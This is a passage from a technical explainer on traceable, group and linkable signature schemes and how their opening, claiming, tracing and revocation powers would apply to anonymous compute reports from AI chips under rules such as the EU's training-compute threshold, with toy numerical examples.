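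*Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model*, by Libert and Yung, describes a variant by Chow that spares the clerks the search. The tracing agent uses the tracing key to calculate the tags in the suspect's signatures, then sends them to whoever holds the signatures, who only has to look for matches. However, Chow's scheme protects anonymity only if an attacker sees no more than a fixed number of signatures from each member. A chip that reports every hour makes 8,760 signatures a year, so the designers would have to set a high limit and replace the chip's keys before the chip reached it.

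### Claiming and denying a report

Raising T7 to the power x′ gives T6, just as raising T5 to the power x gives T4. Only the chip knows x′, so only the chip can claim the report, which it does by proving that it knows x′. Neither the manager nor a clerk can claim it, even with x.

The chip must prove this without giving x′ away. Suppose x′ = 4 and a report contains T7 = 8 and T6 = 2, since 8^4 = 4,096 leaves 2 modulo 23. The chip proves its claim to an auditor in three moves:

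1. The chip picks a random number, say 10, and sends 8^10, which becomes 3.
2. The auditor sends a random challenge, say 2.
3. The chip answers with 10 − 2 × 4 = 2.

The auditor calculates T7^2 × T6^2, where the first exponent is the answer and the second is the challenge. The result is 64 × 4 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3, the number the chip sent at the start. Someone who did not know x′ could prepare a first message that worked for one particular challenge, but would have to guess that challenge in advance. If the challenge has 80 random bits, the chance of guessing it is about one in 2^80. The auditor does not learn x′, because the chip's random number hides it in the answer.

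The chip doesn't need to store any random numbers to claim a report, because the report contains T6 and T7 and the chip has x′. An operator may not want the auditor to pass the claim on, and Kiayias and colleagues suggest a kind of proof that convinces only the intended recipient.

When a claim is a document rather than an interactive exchange, a dishonest member might copy another member's claim and present it as its own. Libert and Yung prevent this by tying each claim to a long-term public key the member has already registered.

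Claiming lets an operator take responsibility for a report, but an innocent operator more often needs to show that a report did *not* come from its chip. The 2004 scheme has no procedure for this. Blazy and Pointcheval added one in *Traceable Signature with Stepping Capabilities*, which lets a member use its signing key to prove that it did or did not make a signature. A suspected operator could then clear itself without revealing the chip's tracing key.

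The option to deny a report can also be used against operators. A regulator could ask all 200 operators in the invented fleet to deny a suspicious report for each of their chips. The chip that could not produce a denial would be the signer, and the regulator would have identified it without the opener's key or permission. Rules on when the opener may act would therefore also need to cover demands for denials.

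Resale creates another problem because the chip holds x′, so whoever controls the chip can make it claim reports, including those it made for its previous owner. A buyer with access to old reports could have the chip try to claim them one at a time to learn which ones came from the seller. The chip could avoid this by rejoining the group with a new certificate and erasing the old x′ when it is sold, but the seller could then no longer claim its past reports.

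### What the security proofs cover

Kiayias and colleagues state the scheme's security as three games that an attacker should almost never win.

In a *misidentification* attack, the attacker controls some of the chips, watches the others sign and may act as a clerk, but does not have the manager's secrets. The attacker wins by producing a valid report that does not open to a chip it controls or that none of those chips' tracing keys match, or by claiming an honest chip's report. The scheme's protection against this attack relies on the strong RSA and decisional Diffie–Hellman assumptions. For a regulator, this protection means that a valid report always leads back to some chip in the group.

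The *anonymity* game tests whether reports hide their signer. The attacker chooses two honest chips, receives a report from one of them and must say which one signed it. The attacker may have the tracing keys of other chips but not of these two. If the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, the attacker should do no better than guessing at random.

The attacker in this game never sees the result of opening a report. Kiayias and colleagues treated opening as an internal matter for the manager. In practice, a regulator might send the opener hundreds of suspicious reports and learn who signed each one, and the proof does not cover an attacker who can do that. Kiayias and colleagues note that covering this case would take stronger encryption. Libert and Yung can add that protection to their own scheme, which increases the signature size from under 2.6 kB to at most 3 kB.

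Anonymity also fails if someone extracts the chip's secrets, since anyone who has x can run the same test as a clerk. A smuggler who took a chip apart and had access to an archive of reports could therefore identify the chip's reports, including those it made long before the theft.

In a *framing* attack, the attacker has the manager's secrets and tries to produce a report that opens or traces to an innocent chip, or to claim that chip's report. The chip is protected by its secret x′, which the attacker could find only by solving the discrete logarithm problem. The strong RSA assumption does not prevent this attack, because the attacker knows the manager's primes.

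Kiayias and colleagues state that the scheme resists framing through tracing as well as through opening, but their equations seem to leave a gap. A dishonest manager knows an innocent chip's x and can issue itself a second certificate that contains the same x and an x′ it chooses. Reports signed with that certificate would carry a valid proof and pass the innocent chip's tracing test. The paper does not discuss this case. Opening such a report would reveal the framing, because the second certificate has a different A. An operator accused on the basis of a trace would therefore have good reason to demand that the matching reports also be opened.

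That check is hard to trust in the 2004 scheme because the manager is also the opener and does not have to prove that it named the right chip. Blazy and Pointcheval separate the two roles and require proof at every step. The opener must prove that it named the right signer and released the right tracing key, and the clerk must prove that a report matches. They also derive the tracing key from the member's own signing secret, so a manager cannot simply combine it with another secret.

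### A tracing key cannot be taken back

The tracing test, T5^x = T4, does not depend on the report's date or the verifier that received it, and the chip uses the same x from the day it joins. A released key can therefore be used to trace the chip's past and future reports at every verifier, including those not involved in the investigation.

Once the clerks have x, the manager cannot limit their tracing. It can order them to delete x, but it cannot check that they kept no copy. It could also have the chip join again with a new x. The old key would not match reports made with the new certificate, but it would still match all the earlier ones. Later designs change the key over time so that an authority can release it from a chosen date onward.

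Kiayias and colleagues point out that a manager can expel a member by publishing x, because verifiers can then test each new signature and reject those that match. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Signatures from Lattices*, give the example of a trading system whose administrator and users need to invalidate a cheat's previous and future transactions. Publishing x may suit a trading system, but it would be a harsh way to exclude a chip from a group. If a thief had extracted the chip's key, the manager would have to publish x to stop the forgeries, which would also expose every genuine report the chip's innocent owner had made.

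The manager's own records are a bigger risk than any single key. The manager picks each x, so it holds the tracing keys of all 50,000 chips from the day they join. It can trace any of them without telling anyone, and the scheme keeps no record of the tracing. A thief who copied the joining records could identify the chip that signed each archived report by trying every key on every report. The 360 million reports stored by day 301 would take at most 18 trillion tests, which 5,000 processor cores could finish in about six weeks at a millisecond per test.

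Blazy and Pointcheval reduce this risk by having the member encrypt its tracing key so that only the opener can read it. The manager stores the encrypted key, so someone who stole the manager's records would also need the opener's secret.

### Versions meant to survive quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could find the prime factors of n and compute discrete logarithms. It could then calculate z from the published values g and y, and use z to open every report. Anyone who had kept a copy of the archive could wait for such a machine and identify all the signers at once, including chips that nobody had suspected. Replacing the scheme at that point would not protect the reports already stored.

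Tran and colleagues set out to build a traceable signature that would withstand this. They rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, because no known quantum algorithm solves these problems efficiently. Each chip has a tracing key x, now a list of numbers, and puts a tag t in every report:

t = M·x + e (mod q)

The chip generates a new table of numbers, M, for each report, and anyone can recalculate M from the report. The letter e now stands for a list of small random errors, also new each time. The errors prevent a verifier from finding x by solving ordinary linear equations, and they make the tag look random to anyone who does not have x. A clerk with the key subtracts M·x from t and checks whether only small numbers are left.

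For a small example, let q = 101, x = 7 and M = (12, 45, 80). Multiplying M by 7 gives 84, 12 and 55 modulo 101. The chip adds the errors 1, −1 and 0 and sends the tag 85, 11, 55. A clerk with the right key subtracts 84, 12 and 55 and gets 1, −1 and 0, which are small enough to be errors, so the report matches. A clerk testing a chip whose key is 9 subtracts 7, 1 and 13 and gets 78, 10 and 42, which are far too large. For full-size parameters, Tran and colleagues prove that the chance of one chip's key matching another chip's report is negligible.

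The lattice scheme also prevents the manager from framing a chip. The chip calculates x from its own secret and proves in every report that it knows that secret, so a manager who has x still cannot sign with it. Tran and colleagues call this step crucial because without it malicious signers could defeat both tracing and the protection against framing. They follow Blazy and Pointcheval in separating the manager from the opener, and their anonymity proof holds even when the attacker can have other reports opened.

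Signature size is likely to be a problem. Tran and colleagues don't give a size in kilobytes, but they say it grows in proportion to λ³ log³ λ, where λ is the security level. Doubling λ would make the signature more than eight times as large. They say the best lattice-based group signatures without tracing are a few hundred kilobytes for a group of about a million members. At 300 kB each, signatures for the invented fleet's 438 million yearly reports would need about 131 terabytes, compared with 1.1 terabytes at Libert and Yung's 2.6 kB. A data centre could store that much, but a scheme that adds tracing and claiming may need more.

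An earlier attempt, *Traceable Signatures using Lattices* (Preethi and Amberker, 2020), presented a lattice-based scheme and a proof that it kept signers anonymous. Tran and colleagues found a critical flaw in the scheme. Each signature contains a value that the member calculates from its fixed secret and a fixed public table, with nothing random added, so the value is the same in every signature that member makes. Preethi and Amberker included the value so that members could later claim their signatures.

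In the invented fleet, this value would work like a serial number. Any verifier could sort its reports by this value and get a complete log of each chip's activity, without a tracing key or anyone's permission. The log would not identify the chip, but opening one report would reveal which chip had produced all the reports in that log. An attacker would also win the anonymity game every time, by collecting one earlier report from each of the two chips and comparing values.

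Other designers make signatures linkable on purpose. *PLATRS* (2026), a lattice scheme for blockchains with restricted membership, lets the signer choose the group it hides in. Only one authority can open a signature, but anyone can link signatures from the same signer. On AI chips, public linking could help verifiers catch one chip answering for two, which they cannot do with fully anonymous reports. Depending on which reports were linkable, it could also let every verifier build the activity logs that anonymous signing was supposed to prevent.

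## Opening reports by what they say

In the 2004 scheme, the opener can open any report. Cryptographers have since published several ways to limit that power in advance. Under *message-dependent opening*, the opener can open a report only if a second authority has given approval for its text. A *bifurcated anonymous signature* contains the signer's identity only if the report meets a set condition. With *accountable tracing signatures*, the opener can identify only members it marked beforehand, and others can later check whom it marked. Applying any of these to AI chips is an inference from the published designs.

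### A report that a training run passed a threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Regulators have to rely on the developers' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or the UK.

Signed reports from the chips could provide a check, but no single chip's count would show that a run had passed the threshold, so the chips would have to add up their counts. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100 GPUs, according to figures cited in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). Each GPU did about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP on average, or roughly 1/4,300 of the threshold.

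*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip with a second processor that could do this. Together, the processors could certify that a model took less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. This is still a proposal, and Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip counting and another 4 years to deploy it widely.

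Suppose the counting works, and every chip in a run that passes the threshold starts signing the statement "This chip belongs to a training run that has passed 10^25 FLOP." At a steady pace, the Llama run would have passed the threshold about 26% of the way through. All 16,384 chips could then have signed that statement for the rest of the run, and it would have been true.

### How message-dependent opening works

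Splitting an opener's key among several people restrains the opener, but those people must then cooperate to open each signature. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019) instead adds a second authority, the *admitter*, which approves messages rather than signatures.

The design relies on *identity-based encryption*, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. Whoever holds the master key can calculate the private key that matches a given text. Libert and Joye, in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, use it in two layers:

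1. At set-up, the opener receives an opening key, the admitter receives the master key and each chip receives a signing key.
2. To sign a message, the chip encrypts its identity with the message itself as the public key. It then encrypts the result again so that only the opener can remove the outer layer.
3. The chip adds a zero-knowledge proof that it is a member and encrypted its real identity.
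4. If the message justifies unmasking, the admitter calculates the private key for that message, called a *token*, and gives it to the opener.
5. The opener removes the outer layer with its own key and the inner layer with the token, and reads the identity.

The opener can repeat the last step for every signature on that message without asking the admitter again. The token does not work on any other message.

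Neither the opener nor the admitter can open a report alone. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening Directly Imply Timed-Release Encryption* (Imura and Emura, 2025) proves that even someone with the opener's key cannot forge a token. But if the two collude, they can open every report.

*On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Watanabe and Emura, 2026) shows that in several existing schemes anyone can check whether a token is genuine. An admitter could therefore publish its tokens to show which statements it had approved. This would be safe because opening also requires the opener's key. However, publication would not reveal a token the admitter had secretly given the opener.

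Tokens also do not expire. Emura and colleagues point out that the opener can keep using its tokens after the admitter has issued all the tokens it wants to and erased its master key. A token for the threshold statement would open past and future reports containing that statement, at every verifier.

### When many honest chips make the same statement

Emura and colleagues give the example of a car park where drivers sign the date as they enter. If someone commits a murder there, the admitter releases the token for that date and the opener identifies everyone who came in that day. Libert and Joye describe a similar search of passengers on a metro line. In both cases, the police want a list of everyone who was present, most of whom will be innocent.

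Ling, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices*, object to this exposure of innocent signers. For the threshold statement, one token would identify all 16,384 chips in a run like Llama's, as well as the chips of every other developer whose run had passed the threshold. It would expose these developers for reporting honestly, but miss any developer that had tampered with its counters to report a smaller total.

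A regulator might accept this, since it has to know who the large developers are to enforce their duties. But if it intends to open every report of this kind, anonymous signatures don't protect anyone who makes such a report, and named reports would be simpler.

The number of honest signers would probably grow too. Ansari notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, while the EU threshold is fixed. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a statement that was rare when lawmakers chose it could soon be common.

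Message-dependent opening suits statements that an honest operator would hardly ever make, such as a report whose software measurement matches a known stolen or malicious program. The authorities would want to find every chip running that program, although some might belong to victims of an attack.

### When every message is unique

The threshold statement above omits the verifier's fresh random number (the *nonce*), which chip reports normally contain. If the nonce is part of the message, no two messages are the same and each token opens only one report, so identifying every chip in the Llama run would take 16,384 tokens. Message-dependent opening then becomes ordinary opening with a second approval. That may still be worth having, but the report's content no longer determines how many reports a token opens. A timestamp accurate to the millisecond would have nearly the same effect as the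 nonce.

A designer could get around this by encrypting the chip's identity under a short label instead of the whole message. The chip would still sign the label, the nonce and the other details together, so nobody could reuse an old report. This changes the published schemes and would need its own security proof. The choice of label would then decide how much one token opens:

| Label | Reports one token opens |
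|---|---|
| "Passed 10^25 FLOP" | All such reports, from any operator and any year |
| The same, plus the date | All such reports from that day |
| The same, plus the date and the verifier's name | All such reports that one verifier received that day |
| The same, plus the nonce | One report |

Adding a run number would limit the token to one training run, but every verifier could then link that run's reports. The labels would also have to come from a fixed list, because an operator writing its own could add a stray space, and the token for the standard wording would not open that operator's reports.

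Some versions would suit a large fleet better than others. Emura and colleagues' smallest signatures take about 455 bytes (3,636 bits), but at a security level below today's standard. Their other scheme needs about 10 kB and limits how many tokens the admitter can ever issue, so unique messages could use up the supply. Libert and Joye remove that limit, but their signatures take 68 kB for a group of a million. Most of the designs also assume a fixed group, whereas chipmakers keep producing new chips. *Dynamic Group Signatures with Message Dependent Opening and Non-Interactive Signing* (Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa, 2023) presents a version that members can join later.

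### Bifurcated signatures leave some reports with no identity inside

Under message-dependent opening, every report contains an encrypted identity, and operators have to trust the two authorities not to decrypt it without good reason. *Bifurcated Signatures* (Libert, Nguyen and colleagues) leaves the identity out of reports that nobody should be able to trace.

They do this with a *predicate*, a test written P(M, id, w). Here M is the message, id is the signer's identity and w is a fact the signer keeps private, such as the exact compute total. The result is 0 if the signature should be traceable and 1 if it should be anonymous. The signer then encrypts this value for the opener:

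(1 − P) × id

Suppose the predicate gives 0 for runs above 10^25 FLOP and 1 for all others. In a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, chip 137 encrypts (1 − 0) × 137 = 137. In a run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it encrypts (1 − 1) × 137 = 0. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the chip applied the test correctly. The chip computes the result before it signs, but verifiers cannot tell whether a signature encrypts the chip's number or 0, so they do not learn whether the run exceeded the threshold.

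Libert and colleagues give the example of private payments that become traceable above a certain amount. There, as here, the exact wording of the message doesn't matter, so a nonce causes no trouble. But the problem of honest signers remains, because all 16,384 chips in the Llama run would put their identities in their reports, and the opener could read them without asking an admitter.

The predicate could reduce this exposure by also checking the signer's credential. It could make a report traceable only if the run is above the threshold *and* the chip has no licence for large training runs. Licensed operators would then stay anonymous, though the opener could not identify them if they broke some other rule.

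Below the threshold, the protection is stronger than in the 2004 scheme. Even someone who broke the encryption with a quantum computer would find only a zero. But this protection depends on an honest set-up. In their security proof, Libert and colleagues use a second method of generating the system's public values, which allows the identity to be extracted from every signature. Outsiders cannot feasibly tell the two methods apart, so a dishonest party running the set-up could secretly use the second one and be able to unmask everyone.

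The proof also shows only that the chip tested the number it had committed to, so the compute total could still be false. To check the total itself, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to a maximum before training and then prove, step by step, that a running count stayed below it. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Their design does not make the chips anonymous, so someone would still have to combine it with a bifurcated signature.

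An operator that knows its next report will be traceable can also decide not to send it. A verifier would notice the missing report if the chips were named, but if they were anonymous, it might see only that the total number of reports had fallen.

### Accountable tracing signatures require marking suspects first

*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) makes traceability depend on the member rather than the message. For each period, the group manager gives every member a certificate that is either traceable or untraceable. Members cannot tell which kind they have, but the manager can later prove to a member that its certificate was untraceable.

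The manager does this by disguising one of two public keys. It knows the traceable key's secret, but nobody should know the untraceable key's secret. In an example using remainders after division by 23, the traceable key is (2, 16), with the secret 4 because 2^4 = 16, and the untraceable key is (2, 13).

To enrol an unsuspected chip, the manager raises both parts of the untraceable key to a random power. A power of 5 gives (9, 4). For a suspect, it does the same with the traceable key, where a power of 3 gives (8, 2). With full-size numbers, neither chip could compute which of the two keys its own disguised key came from. Each chip uses its disguised key to encrypt its identity in every report, and the manager can decrypt only the suspect's identity.

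When the period ends, the manager reveals the number 5 to the unsuspected chip. The chip raises both numbers in (2, 13) to that power and gets (9, 4), which shows that its reports were untraceable. The manager cannot give the suspected chip a similar proof, because turning 2 into 8 requires the power 3, and 13^3 leaves 12, not 2.

If the threshold report uses this scheme, it does not expose honest chips that the manager has not marked, whatever the report's wording or nonce. But if an unmarked chip reports an illegal training run, the manager cannot find out which chip it was. The manager can only mark the chips it suspects and wait for their next reports. Kohlweiss and Miers also describe an extension that recovers a suspect's earlier signatures.

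A manager could mark every chip, and the operators would find out only afterwards. Kohlweiss and Miers accept this because they expect the risk of discovery to deter mass surveillance. If the manager must keep its suspects secret, they suggest that it publish all the disguised keys and prove that the share that is traceable is below a certain limit. The law would also have to set a date for this accounting and treat a refusal as a breach. Their signatures take 11 to 45 kB, and they say the scheme is mostly of theoretical interest. Ling and colleagues describe their version, which is designed to resist quantum computers, as "still far from being practical".

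### A clear trigger, but no way to follow an offender

Deciding in advance which statements allow unmasking makes the law easier to write and to obey. A legislature could publish a list of them, and a court would only have to decide whether a report contained one, not how suspicious an operator was.

Bifurcated signatures give operators the strongest assurance, because no later decision can make an untraceable report traceable. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, reports already signed under the old rule would stay anonymous. An admitter, however, can approve a new statement at any time and make old reports that contain it traceable. Under accountable tracing, operators get no advance notice because they don't know whether the manager has marked them.

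A token for one statement does not let investigators follow the chip that made it. Suppose they use the threshold token and find a chip whose operator had no licence for the run. They will want its earlier reports on location and software, but those contain other statements. Opening them would take more tokens, and each would also unmask every other chip that had made the same statement. If those reports used a bifurcated signature, there may be nothing in them to open.

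Libert and Joye suggest combining the two powers by using a token to identify everyone who signed a suspicious message and then tracing those members' other signatures. This would let investigators trace the unlicensed chip, but it would also let them trace all 16,384 chips in a lawful run, because those chips all signed the same statement. The law would therefore need a second test for tracing, such as proof that the operator had no licence.

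## Tracing from a chosen date onward

A legal test for tracing determines which chips investigators may trace, but not how much of each chip's history they see. The tracing key in the 2004 scheme always reveals the whole history. Other designs release secrets that match only reports made after a chosen date, and some also set an end date. Their designers mainly wanted to exclude a member from a system, not to investigate what it had done, which affects how well the designs would suit AI chips. Applying them to chips is again an inference.

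### Revoking a member by publishing a token

A group needs a way to exclude a member, for example after someone steals the member's key. The manager could give everyone else new keys, but that takes a lot of work in a large group. Under *verifier-local revocation*, the manager only has to tell the verifiers. Boneh and Shacham built a scheme of this kind in *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation* (2004), with signatures about as short as ordinary RSA signatures. They thought it would suit attestation, and mentioned a Microsoft project of the time that needed anonymous reports from PCs.

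Each member has a *revocation token*, which the manager adds to a public list when expelling the member. Verifiers test new signatures against every token on the list and reject those that match.

In simplified form, a member whose token is A picks a fresh random number r and puts T1 = A·u^r and T2 = v^r in its signature. The test uses a *pairing*, an operation written e that multiplies exponents, so that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). The verifier divides T1 by the token and checks whether

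e(T1/A, v) = e(u, T2)

With the right token, T1/A is u^r and both sides equal e(u, v)^r.

The test does not involve a date, so publishing a token exposes a member's old signatures as well as its new ones, just as publishing a tracing key does in the 2004 scheme. Nakanishi and Funabiki's *Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps* (2005) points out that this would be unfair when a member leaves voluntarily or a thief steals its key. For a chip, the equivalents would be an ordinary sale and a break-in at the data centre.

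### A separate token for each day

Nakanishi and Funabiki's scheme has *backward unlinkability*, which means a chip's earlier reports stay unlinkable after it is revoked. The scheme divides time into periods and gives each chip a different token for each period.

Every period has its own public number h. To sign, a chip with the secret x picks a fresh random r and calculates, among other values, T3 = e(g^x, h)^r and T4 = g^r. Its token for that period is B = h^x, and a verifier with the token checks whether

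T3 = e(T4, B)

Suppose x is 3, Monday's public number is g^5 and Tuesday's is g^7. On Monday the chip picks r = 4, so T3 is e(g, g) raised to the power 3 × 5 × 4 = 60. Monday's token is g^15, and pairing it with T4 = g^4 also gives the power 15 × 4 = 60, so the report matches. On Tuesday the chip picks r = 2, so the power in T3 is 3 × 7 × 2 = 42. Pairing Monday's token with Tuesday's T4 = g^2 gives the power 15 × 2 = 30, so the token does not match Tuesday's report.

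The scheme is safe only if nobody knows the exponents 5 and 7. Anyone who knew them could work out g^3 from Monday's token and raise it to the power 7 to get Tuesday's. Nakanishi and Funabiki have the manager choose the public numbers at random, but a dishonest manager could choose the exponents first and compute the public numbers from them. Deriving each public number from a hash of the date would prevent this.

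To trace a chip from day 301, the manager releases its token for day 301, then the one for day 302, and so on. The manager can end the trace on any day by releasing no more tokens. Nakanishi and Funabiki point out that a manager could also exclude a member for specific periods only. Verifiers can identify the chip's reports only from the days whose tokens they receive. Each token covers its whole day, including the hours before the suspicious report.

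#### What the tokens cost

Tracing one chip from day 301 to day 365 takes 65 tokens of 171 bits each, or about 1.4 kB. The public list can still become long, because every revoked chip adds a token each day. Nakanishi and Funabiki shorten it by grouping periods into blocks and adding a token for each block.

With 20-day blocks, tracing a chip revoked on day 305 takes 16 daily tokens to reach the end of the block on day 320, then 3 block tokens for the rest of the year. That is 19 tokens instead of 61. However, signatures grow from 362 to about 553 bytes, and once the manager has released a block's token, it can no longer end the trace partway through that block.

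Testing reports takes much more computation than storing tokens, since each test needs a pairing. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in *Nymble*, reported that one pairing takes tens of milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds per pairing, a verifier in the invented fleet could search a day's 300,000 reports for one chip in 50 minutes. Checking the same reports against a list of 500 revoked chips would take 17 days of processor time. Today's processors are faster, but the work still grows with the length of the list. Yue et al. note that some newer schemes check signatures faster by putting linkable parts in them, but don't consider backward unlinkability.

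#### Who can still see the past

The manager generates every chip's secret x, so it can calculate any chip's token for any day, past or future. It can also sign as any chip. Backward unlinkability therefore limits what verifiers can learn, but not what the manager can.

A manager could limit itself by calculating all the tokens for the coming year, deleting the secrets, and then deleting each day's tokens at the end of that day. A year's tokens for 50,000 chips would take up only about 390 MB. But nobody outside could confirm that the manager had deleted anything.

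As in the 2004 scheme, a thief who extracts the chip's secret and has access to the archive can identify the chip's old reports. Daily tokens don't prevent this, because the thief can use x to calculate the token for any past day.

### A chain of seeds for vehicle certificates

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for American cars that needs only one release per revoked car. The cars broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second so that other cars can warn their drivers of a collision. The cars sign these broadcasts, but if they used a permanent certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow a car.

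Each car gets at least 20 certificates a week, none of which identifies it, and switches between them, for example every five minutes. Anyone can link messages signed with the same certificate during that week, so this is not a group signature.

In January 2017, the US Department of Transportation proposed requiring light vehicles to make such broadcasts. Brecht and colleagues had built a proof of concept and were preparing it for the department's pilot programme. The industry has continued to work on such credentials, for example in 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025).

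A car may store three years of certificates, or about 3,100, so a list naming every certificate of every revoked car would be too long. Instead, each certificate contains a *linkage value* calculated from a secret *linkage seed* that changes every week. An organisation called a linkage authority picks a random starting seed s0 for the car and calculates the seeds for the first three weeks as follows:

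- s1 = H(ID, s0)
- s2 = H(ID, s1)
- s3 = H(ID, s2)

H is a hash function and ID is the authority's identifier. The week's seed serves as an encryption key for producing that week's linkage values.

If the authority publishes s2, anyone can hash it to get s3 and keep hashing to get the values for later weeks. To get s1, they would have to find an input that hashes to s2, and the only known way to do that is to guess.

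As a small example, replace the hash with a simpler rule: square the seed and keep the last two digits. If s0 is 37, then 37² = 1,369, so s1 is 69. The next two seeds are 61 and 21. Suppose the authority publishes the seed for week 2:

| Week | Seed | Can someone who has only 61 calculate it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | No, because 19, 31, 69 and 81 all lead to 61 |
| 2 | 61 | Already published |
| 3 | 21 | Yes, because 61² = 3,721 |

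An attacker could find the right seed by testing all four candidates against old certificates. A real seed has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10^19 years.

*Birthday attacks* take less work because they compare each guess with many targets at once. *Privacy-Preserving Certificate Linkage/Revocation in VANETs Without Linkage Authorities* describes two such attacks on the system's revocation process and fixes for both. The formula above suggests how one could work. Because an authority uses the same ID for every car, an attacker could compare each guess with every seed the authority has published. With 10,000 published seeds, finding an earlier seed for one of those cars would be about 10,000 times faster, but still far from feasible.

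#### How the authorities release a seed

A single linkage authority could recognise all of a car's certificates, so the system has two, each with its own chain. The certificate issuer combines their results into a linkage value that neither authority can calculate alone. It compares the results bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

When a car misbehaves, the authorities proceed as follows:

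1. Other cars report the suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority, along with the certificate used to sign them.
2. The misbehaviour authority asks the certificate issuer for the reference number of the request that produced the certificate.
3. It sends this number to the registration authority, which knows which car made the request. The registration authority stops issuing certificates to the car and supplies the identifiers of its two chains, but doesn't say which car it is.
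4. The two linkage authorities use the identifiers to look up the seeds for the current week.
5. The misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds.

The trace starts with the week in which the authorities publish the car's seeds, even if the offence came earlier. If a car sends false messages in week 10 and the authorities publish its seeds in week 14, its certificates from weeks 10 to 13 stay unlinkable. The seeds cover all of week 14, including the days before publication.

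Anyone with the list and recordings of the car's messages, not only the police, can follow the car from then on. Brecht and colleagues say a revocation cannot be undone, and the owner would have to set the device up again from the beginning. However, the car gets no new certificates, so the trail ends when its stored ones run out, after three years at most.

Each entry on the list takes about 40 bytes, however many weeks it covers, so 10,000 entries take about 400 KB. Receivers calculate the revoked cars' linkage values once a week. They can then check each message by looking up its value, which is much faster than computing a pairing for every revoked member.

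An AI chip that reports every hour would need 168 certificates a week to use a new one for each report. The invented fleet would use 438 million a year, far fewer than the 300 billion that Brecht and colleagues planned for 300 million vehicles.

If chips had to fetch new certificates frequently, the issuer could also exclude one by refusing to give it any more. Brecht and colleagues thought this method impractical for cars, which are often offline, but chips in data centres could use it. Nobody would have to publish a seed, so excluding a chip would not make its reports linkable.

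#### When the authorities keep the first seed

Hashing hides past seeds only from people who do not have an earlier seed. In the vehicle system, each linkage authority stores its first seed for each car. If a court ordered both authorities to cooperate, they could recalculate all of a car's seeds since it joined.

An authority could give up this power by replacing s0 with s1 at the end of the first week, then s1 with s2, and so on. But the registration authority holds a chain identifier that is an encrypted copy of s0, which the linkage authority can decrypt. So the linkage authority would also have to destroy its decryption key, and the system would need a different kind of identifier.

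Even if every old seed were deleted, the registration authority and the issuer could list all of a car's certificates by combining their records. The registration authority stores the reference numbers of each car's certificate requests, and the issuer stores the certificate that goes with each number. Brecht and colleagues use much the same method to revoke other kinds of certificate, which have no linkage values.

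The main protection from the authorities is therefore that separate organisations hold the records, so at least two of them have to collude to track a car. If a law promised that nobody could trace a chip's history from before a certain date, it would also have to require the authorities to delete these issuing records.

### Nymble's trace ends with the day

Tsang and colleagues designed Nymble for websites that receive visitors through Tor. Some sites block Tor completely because a few of its users vandalise pages. Nymble lets a site block one anonymous user for the rest of the day without learning who that user is.

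The day is a *linkability window*, divided into 288 periods of five minutes. The user first contacts a pseudonym manager, which supplies a pseudonym for the day. It sees the user's internet address but doesn't learn which website the user visits. The user takes the pseudonym to a second organisation, the Nymble manager, which issues one ticket per period for a particular website without learning the user's address.

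The tickets come from a hash chain like the one for cars, but with a new starting seed for each user, website and day. Suppose someone vandalises a page in period 100, at 8:15 am, and the site complains in period 150, at 12:25 pm. The Nymble manager decrypts the seed inside the offending ticket, hashes it forward 50 times and gives the result to the site.

The site can now recognise the user's tickets from period 150 until midnight as the vandal's. It cannot recognise the user's other connections from that morning, even those made between the vandalism and the complaint. If the site complains about two tickets from the same user, the manager supplies a real seed for only one and a random number for the other, so the site cannot use complaints to link old visits.

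At midnight everyone deletes their records and starts again with new keys. Tsang and colleagues give two reasons: an internet address may pass to a different person, and they want past bad behaviour to stop counting against a user after a while. AI chips also change hands, and closing the window whenever a chip was sold or rented to a new customer would keep the next user out of the trace.

The length of the window also sets a deadline for complaints, because the manager accepts them only during the window in which the offence took place. With one-day windows, a regulator that noticed a suspicious report four days late could not start a trace. A 90-day window would give it more time, but a trace could then last almost 90 days.

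Nymble is better at blocking users than at following them. Before sending a ticket, the user's software checks the site's blocklist and disconnects if the user is on it. A chip that did the same would stop reporting as soon as the manager added it to the blocklist, so investigators would have no new reports to link.

In tests on a laptop, a site using the system took less than a millisecond to check a ticket against 500 blocked users. The blocklist took up 17 KB, and a user's tickets for one day and one site took up about 59 KB. Tsang and colleagues estimated that a check against 1,000 entries under Boneh and Shacham's scheme would take tens of seconds.

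This speed requires users to trust the Nymble manager more. The manager calculates each first seed from the pseudonym, the website, the date and its own secret key. It can also decrypt a value in each ticket that is the same in all of a user's tickets for that site that day. If the manager secretly kept its keys after midnight, it could still group a site's old tickets by user years later. A dishonest manager can also frame someone by issuing them the tickets of a user who is already blocked.

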